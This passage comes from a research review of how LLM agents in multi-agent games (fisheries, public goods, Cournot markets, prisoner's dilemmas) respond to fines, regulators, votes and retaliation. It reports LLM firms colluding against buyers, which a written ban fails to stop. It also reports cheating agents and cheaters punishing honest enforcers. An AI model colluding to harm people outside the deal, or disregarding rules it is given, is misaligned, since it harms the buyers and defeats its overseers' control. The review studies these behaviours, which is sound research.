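The regulator first issues a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 units, and finally suspends an agent from production and trade for three rounds. The regulator made no difference in the first 50 rounds, but it later prevented the decline that occurred when agents could only exchange messages. The fines cannot have reformed programs that always cheat, so the suspensions may have prevented the decline. But the regulator also penalised agents that produced or traded too little, which could have kept the honest ones more active.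 The mediator did better still. It executes a trade for both parties if they ask it to, so neither can cheat and no penalties are needed.

The judge hears complaints about cheating. Filing a complaint costs 1 unit, and the filer loses another 2 if it is invalid. If the judge finds the accused guilty, the accused pays 5 units, 3 of which go to the victim. A victim therefore gains a net 2 units if the complaint succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so filing is worthwhile on average when the chance of success is above 60 percent. The judge decides from a public ledger, so most real victims could probably have expected to win.

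Ng and Shen explain that the fees discouraged complaints and that agents left peer punishment to each other. This cannot be the whole explanation, because unused penalties don't reduce earnings, and both groups earned far less than the group with messages only, even before the first cheating program arrived. If peer punishment caused the whole shortfall of 129 units in the first 50 rounds, each agent must have spent an average of about 0.65 units per round on it, which does not fit the claim that agents left punishment to others. The extra options may also have discouraged trade in some other way. Each condition had only one run, so chance could account for the smaller differences in the table, including the regulator's 7 percent advantage over messages alone.

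### Written and enforced prohibitions

The market in *Institutional AI* allows a direct comparison between telling agents not to do something and penalising them for it. Two firms each decide how much of two products to make, and the price of each product falls as its total output rises. The firms can raise their profits if each specialises in a different product. This cooperation between the firms is collusion against the buyers, who pay higher prices, so here the enforcer tries to break it up.

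Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three regimes, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs. The first regime had no rules. In the second, the prompt banned collusion. In the third, software checked the firms' public output figures for signs of collusion and gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Firms could return to good standing when a penalty expired or their conduct improved.

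Without rules, the average level of collusion was 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and half the markets reached the severe level. Enforcement reduced the average to 1.8 and the share of markets at the severe level to 5.6 percent. A written ban produced no reliable improvement. The design follows an earlier experiment in which firms played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

The enforcer never rewrote the quantities that firms chose, so apart from any suspensions, collusion must have fallen because the firms chose differently. This is much better evidence of deterrence than the fishery experiments provide. However, firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover, while firms under the written ban received no such feedback. Running markets with the notices but no actual fines would show how much of the effect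 came from the notices.

Agents don't always distinguish between the two kinds of prohibition when they write rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, one group playing a public goods game required everyone to contribute at least 1 percent of their wealth and declared that any shortfall would be deducted automatically. No software carried out the deduction, so the agents read the rule and decided for themselves whether to follow it. The policies that agents voted on in Gupta and colleagues' fishery were not binding either.

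### What makes a sanction acceptable

A penalty can be bad even if it reliably changes behaviour. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in a position paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, that agent societies don't necessarily need more punishment. They want researchers to study the institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and to test different enforcers and different ways to repair cooperation after it breaks down. The experiments on votes and enforcers include many of these features, but they rarely vary one while keeping the penalty the same.

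An agent can interpret a sanction if it knows what it did wrong and what to do next. The notices in *Institutional AI* give firms much of this information. Ye and Steinhardt's agents see a list of removed agents but not the reports that led to the removals. Neither experiment compares the same penalty with and without an explanation.

Restitution is proportional in one respect, because an agent that took more has more to give back. But it also confiscates the share that the agent could safely have caught. Comparing restitution with ejection doesn't isolate the effect of proportionality, because only restitution returns the stolen fish to the lake. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspensions or limits on activity as alternatives to removal. These would harm wrongly accused agents less but might deter less, and Ye and Steinhardt leave that trade-off to future work.

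Their removals are also irreversible, whereas penalties can be reversed in *Institutional AI* and in Ng and Shen's market, where the regulator becomes more lenient after two clean rounds. To test whether such leniency helps, an experimenter would have to make the penalties irreversible and leave everything else unchanged. Johnson also proposes sanctions that grow with repeated offences, but the simulation never triggered them.

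Legitimacy is the hardest of the four to test. A majority vote may make a penalty more acceptable to the group, but *Restitution Over Deterrence* reports no condition in which the software returns the fish without a vote. Voters can also harm someone who has broken no rule. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five fishers vote on whether to expel a named member because the lake can feed only four.

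A vote among agents also leaves out people affected by the result. The position paper's poster argues that humans should have a say in the values built into agent institutions as long as they bear the consequences. In the *Institutional AI* market, the buyers who pay for collusion are represented only by a formula that turns output into prices, so they cannot influence what counts as an offence or how severe the penalty is.

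## Whether models keep paying to punish, and whether they retaliate

Under peer punishment, agents must decide each round whether to pay to punish a free-rider, and the agents they punish may retaliate. A regulator or a binding vote spares them that decision. In 50-round games, people nearly stopped punishing and still cooperated. If a group of language models stops punishing, however, that may mean either that punishment has worked or that cooperation is starting to collapse.

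### Two ways punishment can fade

Punishment can fade because free-riders have reformed and the threat alone keeps them in line. It can also fade because punishers stop paying while others go on free-riding. The number of punishment points falls either way. To tell the two apart, write the total in a round as

P = qW,

where W is the number of tokens that players withhold and q is the number of points they receive per withheld token. Suppose four players use the standard prices, a fee of 1 and a fine of 3.

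| | Tokens withheld (W) | Points assigned (P) | Points per withheld token (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Round 10, if the threat suffices | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Round 10, if punishers have given up | 50 | 3 | 0.06 |

At these prices, free-riding is unprofitable when the others assign more than 0.2 points per withheld token. It would still be unprofitable in the middle row, but it is profitable again in the bottom row, even though the group assigns the same three points.

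Calculating q requires a record of each player's contribution in every round and of who gave points to whom. The researcher needs to count points given to full contributors separately, because they raise q without deterring free-riders. The researcher also needs to track who punishes. If three players shared the fees in round 1 and only one pays them in round 10, the other two have become second-order free-riders, even if q has not changed yet.

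When nobody withholds anything, q is undefined, so it can't show whether the group would still punish. An experimenter can find out by having a scripted player free-ride in a late round, or by removing the option to punish. When Fehr and Gächter removed it, contributions dropped at once, so the threat of punishment had been sustaining them. Gupta and colleagues also switched punishment off partway through, but only for their rule-based agents.

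The answer can also depend on the standard from which W is measured. In one of Zheng and colleagues' five-round games, the agents punished early and then stopped, and contributions held at 56 percent of the endowment. If the group had come to accept 56 percent, there was nobody left to punish, but if the standard is full contribution, the agents stopped punishing while they were still withholding 44 percent.

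Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, come closest to publishing the record needed to answer these questions. They had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1986 Norms Game. Each agent either takes a test honestly and scores about 50 points or cheats and scores about 30 more, and the software then reveals who cheated. The agents discuss the scores, speaking one at a time. A speaker can name the next speaker or punish someone by name, which takes 20 points from the speaker and 90 from the target.

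In one version, GPT-4 wrote a short personality for each agent. After each game, high-scoring personalities spread and low-scoring ones tended to die out. Horiguchi and colleagues ran five populations for 40 such generations. Cheaters soon disappeared from two of them, but cheating remained common in a third. Generations with more cheating generally had more punishment, and there is no sign that agents stopped punishing where cheating continued. But selection removed the cheaters, so no agent had to learn from a fine or keep giving up some of its score to punish others over 40 games.

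### One-shot tests of willingness to pay

Most of the direct evidence on whether models will pay to punish comes from single decisions. Li and Shirado ran two such tests, 100 times per model. In second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points, which the game doubled, and the partner has given nothing. In third-party punishment, the model sees one participant gain 30 points by taking from another, who loses 50. In both tests, the model can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

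| Punished, out of 100 trials | As the victim | As an observer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

As victims, the reasoning models punished less often than the non-reasoning models from the same company. As observers, o1 and the Gemini reasoning model also punished less often, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern as DeepSeek-R1 when its extended thinking was on. Which company made the model mattered at least as much as whether it was a reasoning model. Both Gemini models punished far more often as victims than either OpenAI model.

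The two tests differ in more than who the victim is, so GPT-4o's scores of 13 and 98 don't necessarily show that it defends others but not itself. The observed offender takes something, while the partner only fails to give. Removing 30 points cancels the taker's whole gain but leaves the ungenerous partner 70 points ahead. The prompts also describe future interaction as uncertain, so a model could punish to influence a later round.

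This difference matters for predictions about public goods games, where the potential punishers are usually victims too. Suppose three contributors, all o1 agents, decide independently whether to punish a free-rider. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.41³, or about 93 percent, if they punish at o1's rate as an observer, but only 1 − 0.96³, or about 12 percent, if they punish at its rate as a victim.

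*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied the fee for punishing and the size of the offence. An observer with 10 points sees one player divide 30 points with another, in splits from 15:15 to 20:10. For a fee of 0 to 9 points, the observer can wipe out everything the divider kept. Each participant made 60 decisions, one for each combination of split and fee, and met a new pair of players every time. The researchers tested 1,017 people and gave their demographic and psychological profiles to 1,017 agents on each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

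All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the fee rose. The models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high, so they punished slightly unfair dividers about as often as very unfair ones. The fee affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when the fee was high. The fee affected the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, more than the other two.

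Participants also rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were. Liu and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to predicting a participant's choices. The fee's share was 31 percent for people and between 11 and 28 percent for the models. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the pleasantness rating contributed most, at 43 and 41 percent. Agents punished more when the prompt asked for these ratings. Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a very negative rating tends to follow it with a choice that fits.

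If the all-or-nothing pattern carried over to a repeated game, agents would punish someone who contributes 19 tokens almost as readily as someone who contributes none. A free-rider would then gain little by raising its contribution halfway, and agents would keep punishing as long as anyone fell slightly short. Such agents would be very different from the ones in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, who preferred rewards.

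Models also seem to overestimate how much people punish. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used 450 human-annotated scenarios to test models' predictions of how people react when someone breaks a social norm. They warn that simulations based on such predictions may contain too much punishment and too little tolerance and restraint. An agent with this bias might obey a norm without anyone paying to enforce it. The bias may also make agents stricter than people when they play human roles, as in *Outraged AI*.

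### Punishing with and without an audience

An agent may pay to punish because others will see it do so. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tests this by adapting an experiment on humans for GPT-4o. The agent sees a player keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it, and can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. In a second stage, a new partner decides how much money to entrust to the agent. The experimenter triples that amount, and the agent decides how much to return. In the public condition, the agent is told that the new partner will learn whether it punished. In the private condition, it is told that the partner will not.

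Across 400 runs, 64.8 percent of agents punished in public and 48.9 percent in private. Cross and colleagues attribute the difference to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained in private to an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness.

The size of that remainder depends on the personas the researchers assigned. Without personas, every GPT-4o agent punished. This is similar to Li and Shirado's test, where GPT-4o punished as an observer in 98 of 100 trials. The persona prompt asked each agent to describe its approach to fairness versus maximising its own payoff, which gave some agents a reason to save the $2. With different personas, the private rate could be much higher or lower.

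Punishers did not earn back the fee through their reputation, either. Partners entrusted punishers with 50 percent of their money on average and other agents with 41 percent. If these partners also started with $10, a punisher received about $15.00 after tripling and another agent about $12.30. Punishers returned 55 percent of what they received and the others 45 percent, so both kept just under $7, but the punishers had already spent $2. Even a punisher that returned only 45 percent would have gained about $1.50 from its better reputation, less than the fee.

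### What one choice predicts about round 50

A one-shot test estimates how readily a model punishes a particular offence at a particular price before anything else has happened, which helps predict the first round. If hardly any agents punish at the start, free-riders have no reason to fear a fine, and the threat of one is unlikely to develop later.

By round 50, an agent may have paid many fees, seen a free-rider ignore the punishment, and noticed that others contribute without punishing. Assigning one punishment point per round would have cost it 50 tokens, or two and a half rounds of endowment. If it knows that round 50 is the last, it has no future cooperation to protect. A one-shot test includes none of these conditions, so a rate of 98 percent in such a test is weak evidence of whether the agent will still pay to punish in round 50.

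GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot games, but how well this predicted its behavior in Li and Shirado's ten-round public goods game depended on the other agents in its group. In groups of four GPT-4o agents, cooperation stayed extremely high for all ten rounds. In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, GPT-4o began at about 95 percent but cooperated less and less, and the group ended below 50 percent. The game had no punishment stage, but willingness to punish could depend just as strongly on the rest of the group.

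### People who can strike back

Most experiments on peer punishment protect punishers by hiding who punished whom. *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikos Nikiforakis, 2008) removed that protection by letting players learn who had punished them and pay to punish those players in return. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

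Retaliation can add substantially to the cost of punishing. Suppose that, at the standard flat prices, every punishment point has a 25 percent chance of drawing one point in return. The expected cost of assigning a point then rises from 1 token to 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75. In the four-player game, the five points that deter a complete free-rider would cost a lone punisher 8.75 tokens on average instead of 5. A reformed free-rider's contributions bring the punisher 8 tokens per round, so one round no longer covers the cost.

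In *Altruistic Punishment and the Threat of Feuds* (2011), Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann followed each contribution stage with several punishment stages, so a player could answer counter-punishment with more punishment. People were again less willing to punish free-riders when a feud could follow. A low rate of punishment in such a game can therefore reflect fear of starting a feud, even if few feuds break out.

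### What a feud needs

A feud can develop between two agents only if the target knows who punished it, can recognise that agent later, has a way to retaliate, and still remembers the punishment when it gets the chance. The experiments with language models vary widely in how far they meet these conditions.

| | Target knows the punisher | Stable identities | Chance to strike back | Memory of the fine |
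|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No | No, new labels every round | Next round | Up to five rounds |
| Teo | No | Fixed group | Next round | None in the published prompts |
| Gupta and colleagues | Not among the listed observations | Yes, ID numbers | Next round | Recent results |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Possibly, from the record of punishments | Yes, player numbers | Next round | Earlier rounds |
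| Horiguchi and colleagues | Yes, by name | Yes, within a game | Same discussion | Same discussion |

Agents can't feud with a known opponent in either game, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffle the agents' labels and Teo makes fines anonymous. Teo's near-zero correlation for retaliation therefore doesn't show that the models are forgiving.

Madmoun and Lahlou's game is a more promising place to look for retaliation. One of their agents refrained from punishing because it might start a cycle of retaliation, a concern that also held people back in Nikiforakis's experiments. To find feuds, one would have to check the game's logs for pairs of agents that punish each other in turn. In the dining game of Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, agents know who has punished, but the researchers assigned all the strategies, and none includes revenge.

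Horiguchi and colleagues did observe open counter-punishment. They gave each agent scores from 1 to 7 for vengefulness and boldness in its prompt. They formed four kinds of group, one for each combination of high or low scores on the two traits, and ran ten games with each kind, allowing up to 21 turns of discussion per game. Groups high in both traits punished most, but their games varied widely. Everyone punished each other in one game, while in two others the agents kept each other in check and nobody punished.

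In two other games, an honest agent punished a cheater, and a different cheater then punished the honest agent. The cheaters said they were protecting agents that used the same strategy. Nearly everyone cheated in two games, including the one in which everyone punished each other. In these games, agents punished those who had punished cheating, because they considered such punishment disruptive. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, Axelrod's term for a norm about enforcing norms. But these agents did the opposite of what Axelrod's metanorm requires, which is to punish people who fail to punish cheats.

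Cheaters with a few allies can make enforcement the worst choice in the game by retaliating. An honest agent that punishes one cheater and is punished once in return ends with 50 − 20 − 90 = −60 points. The cheater it punished ends with 50 + 30 − 90 = −10, and an honest agent that stays out of the conflict keeps 50.

This is evidence that GPT-4 agents can retaliate when their prompts assign them a vengeful character, but not that they would retaliate without one. Groups with low vengefulness or low boldness consistently punished little. The games also lasted only one discussion, too short to show whether two agents would keep retaliating against each other over many rounds. In a separate experiment in which scores determined which traits spread, punishments rose once and then settled over 40 generations. However, each agent in that experiment had only one turn to speak on average, so a punished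 agent often had no chance to respond.

No published experiment appears to run the same language-model game with and without counter-punishment, as Nikiforakis did with people. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the threat of retaliation makes models less willing to punish. Comparing public and private punishment would not answer the question either. In Cross and colleagues' experiment, an audience encouraged punishment, but the target could not retaliate.

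### Retaliation and forgiveness between two agents

Two-player games provide better evidence of how a model reacts to an injury, because the agent knows who caused it. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, staged a betrayal for an agent running on Gemini Pro. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each firm i earns

π_i = x_i(15 − x_1 − x_2),

where x_i is its output. If both firms produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1. If each produces the selfish best response to the other, both produce 5 and earn 25.

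In round 6, the software raised the opponent's output to 5.625, the most profitable choice against a firm that produces 3.75. The agent responded by raising its own output to 5. In round 7, the software cut the opponent's output to 2.5 as an apology, and the agent returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe the agent's behavior as retaliation followed by forgiveness.

The formula suggests that the retaliation was mostly self-defence. Against an opponent producing 5.625, the agent earns 21.1 if it stays at 3.75 and 21.9 if it produces 5. Its most profitable response is about 4.7, which earns only 0.1 more than 5 does. Only the step from 4.7 to 5 resembles costly punishment, because the agent gave up 0.1 to reduce its opponent's earnings by another 1.8. It gave up much more by forgiving. Against an opponent producing 2.5, it earned 32.8 by producing 3.75 but could have earned 39.1 by producing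 6.25.

The agent may have been following instructions to retaliate. For their other game, in which agents bid for a resource, Yao and colleagues print a cooperative prompt that tells agents to match low bids and to punish exploitation in the next round. If the producing agent received similar advice, its retaliation is better evidence of obedience than of resentment. The published perturbation is also a single sequence. Near the end of the game, cooperation faded without a prior betrayal. An agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and played its selfish best response in the final round.

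Data from repeated prisoner's dilemmas cover more models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated, and how often after its partner defected.

| Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
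| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Most of these models come close to tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats the partner's last move. Llama 3.3 70B, the exception, cooperated more with partners that had just defected. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* argues that the Anthropic models avoid permanent mutual defection because they forgive 4 to 9 percent of defections.

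Strict reciprocity can produce something like a feud even without fines. Suppose two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 are cooperating, each responding only to the other's last move at the rates in the table, and one of them defects once. In the next round, the other will probably defect while the first returns to cooperating. The first will then probably defect in response, and so on. Each round has an 89 percent chance of being followed by another in which exactly one of them defects, so the feud lasts about nine rounds on average. It ends in mutual defection 62 percent of the time and in mutual cooperation otherwise.

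With two copies of Gemini 3 Flash, the exchange lasts about six rounds and ends in mutual defection more than 98 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, 167 rounds then pass on average before either copy cooperates again, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 4.6. In most ten-round experiments, a permanent breakdown would look the same as one that ends after 11 rounds.

These newer models retaliate more than earlier models seem to have. *CoopEval* cites a 2025 finding that earlier models were especially forgiving and rarely retaliated, compared with people in the same game. Results on revenge from GPT-4 or Qwen 2.5 may therefore not apply to current models.

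Longer memory may make forgiveness harder. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much history agents could see, from none to the previous 80 rounds, in four social dilemmas with seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. The agents faced the same one or two opponents throughout and knew that another round was very likely to follow. The study concludes that longer recall erodes agents' intention to cooperate. None of the four games had fines. In games that do, an agent needs some memory to learn from a punishment, but the result suggests that a long record may also give it more reasons to withhold cooperation.

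*From Apology to Action* (2026) addresses a separate question, whether an offender can repair the damage. The experimenter sets the outcome of one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing again, both agents decide independently whether to apologise and, in a second experiment, whether to offer compensation. Their next choices show whether an agent that apologises goes on to defect. The same design could test for feuds if the experimenter imposed a fine attributed to a named player and let the target choose between paying to retaliate, accepting the fine and offering compensation.
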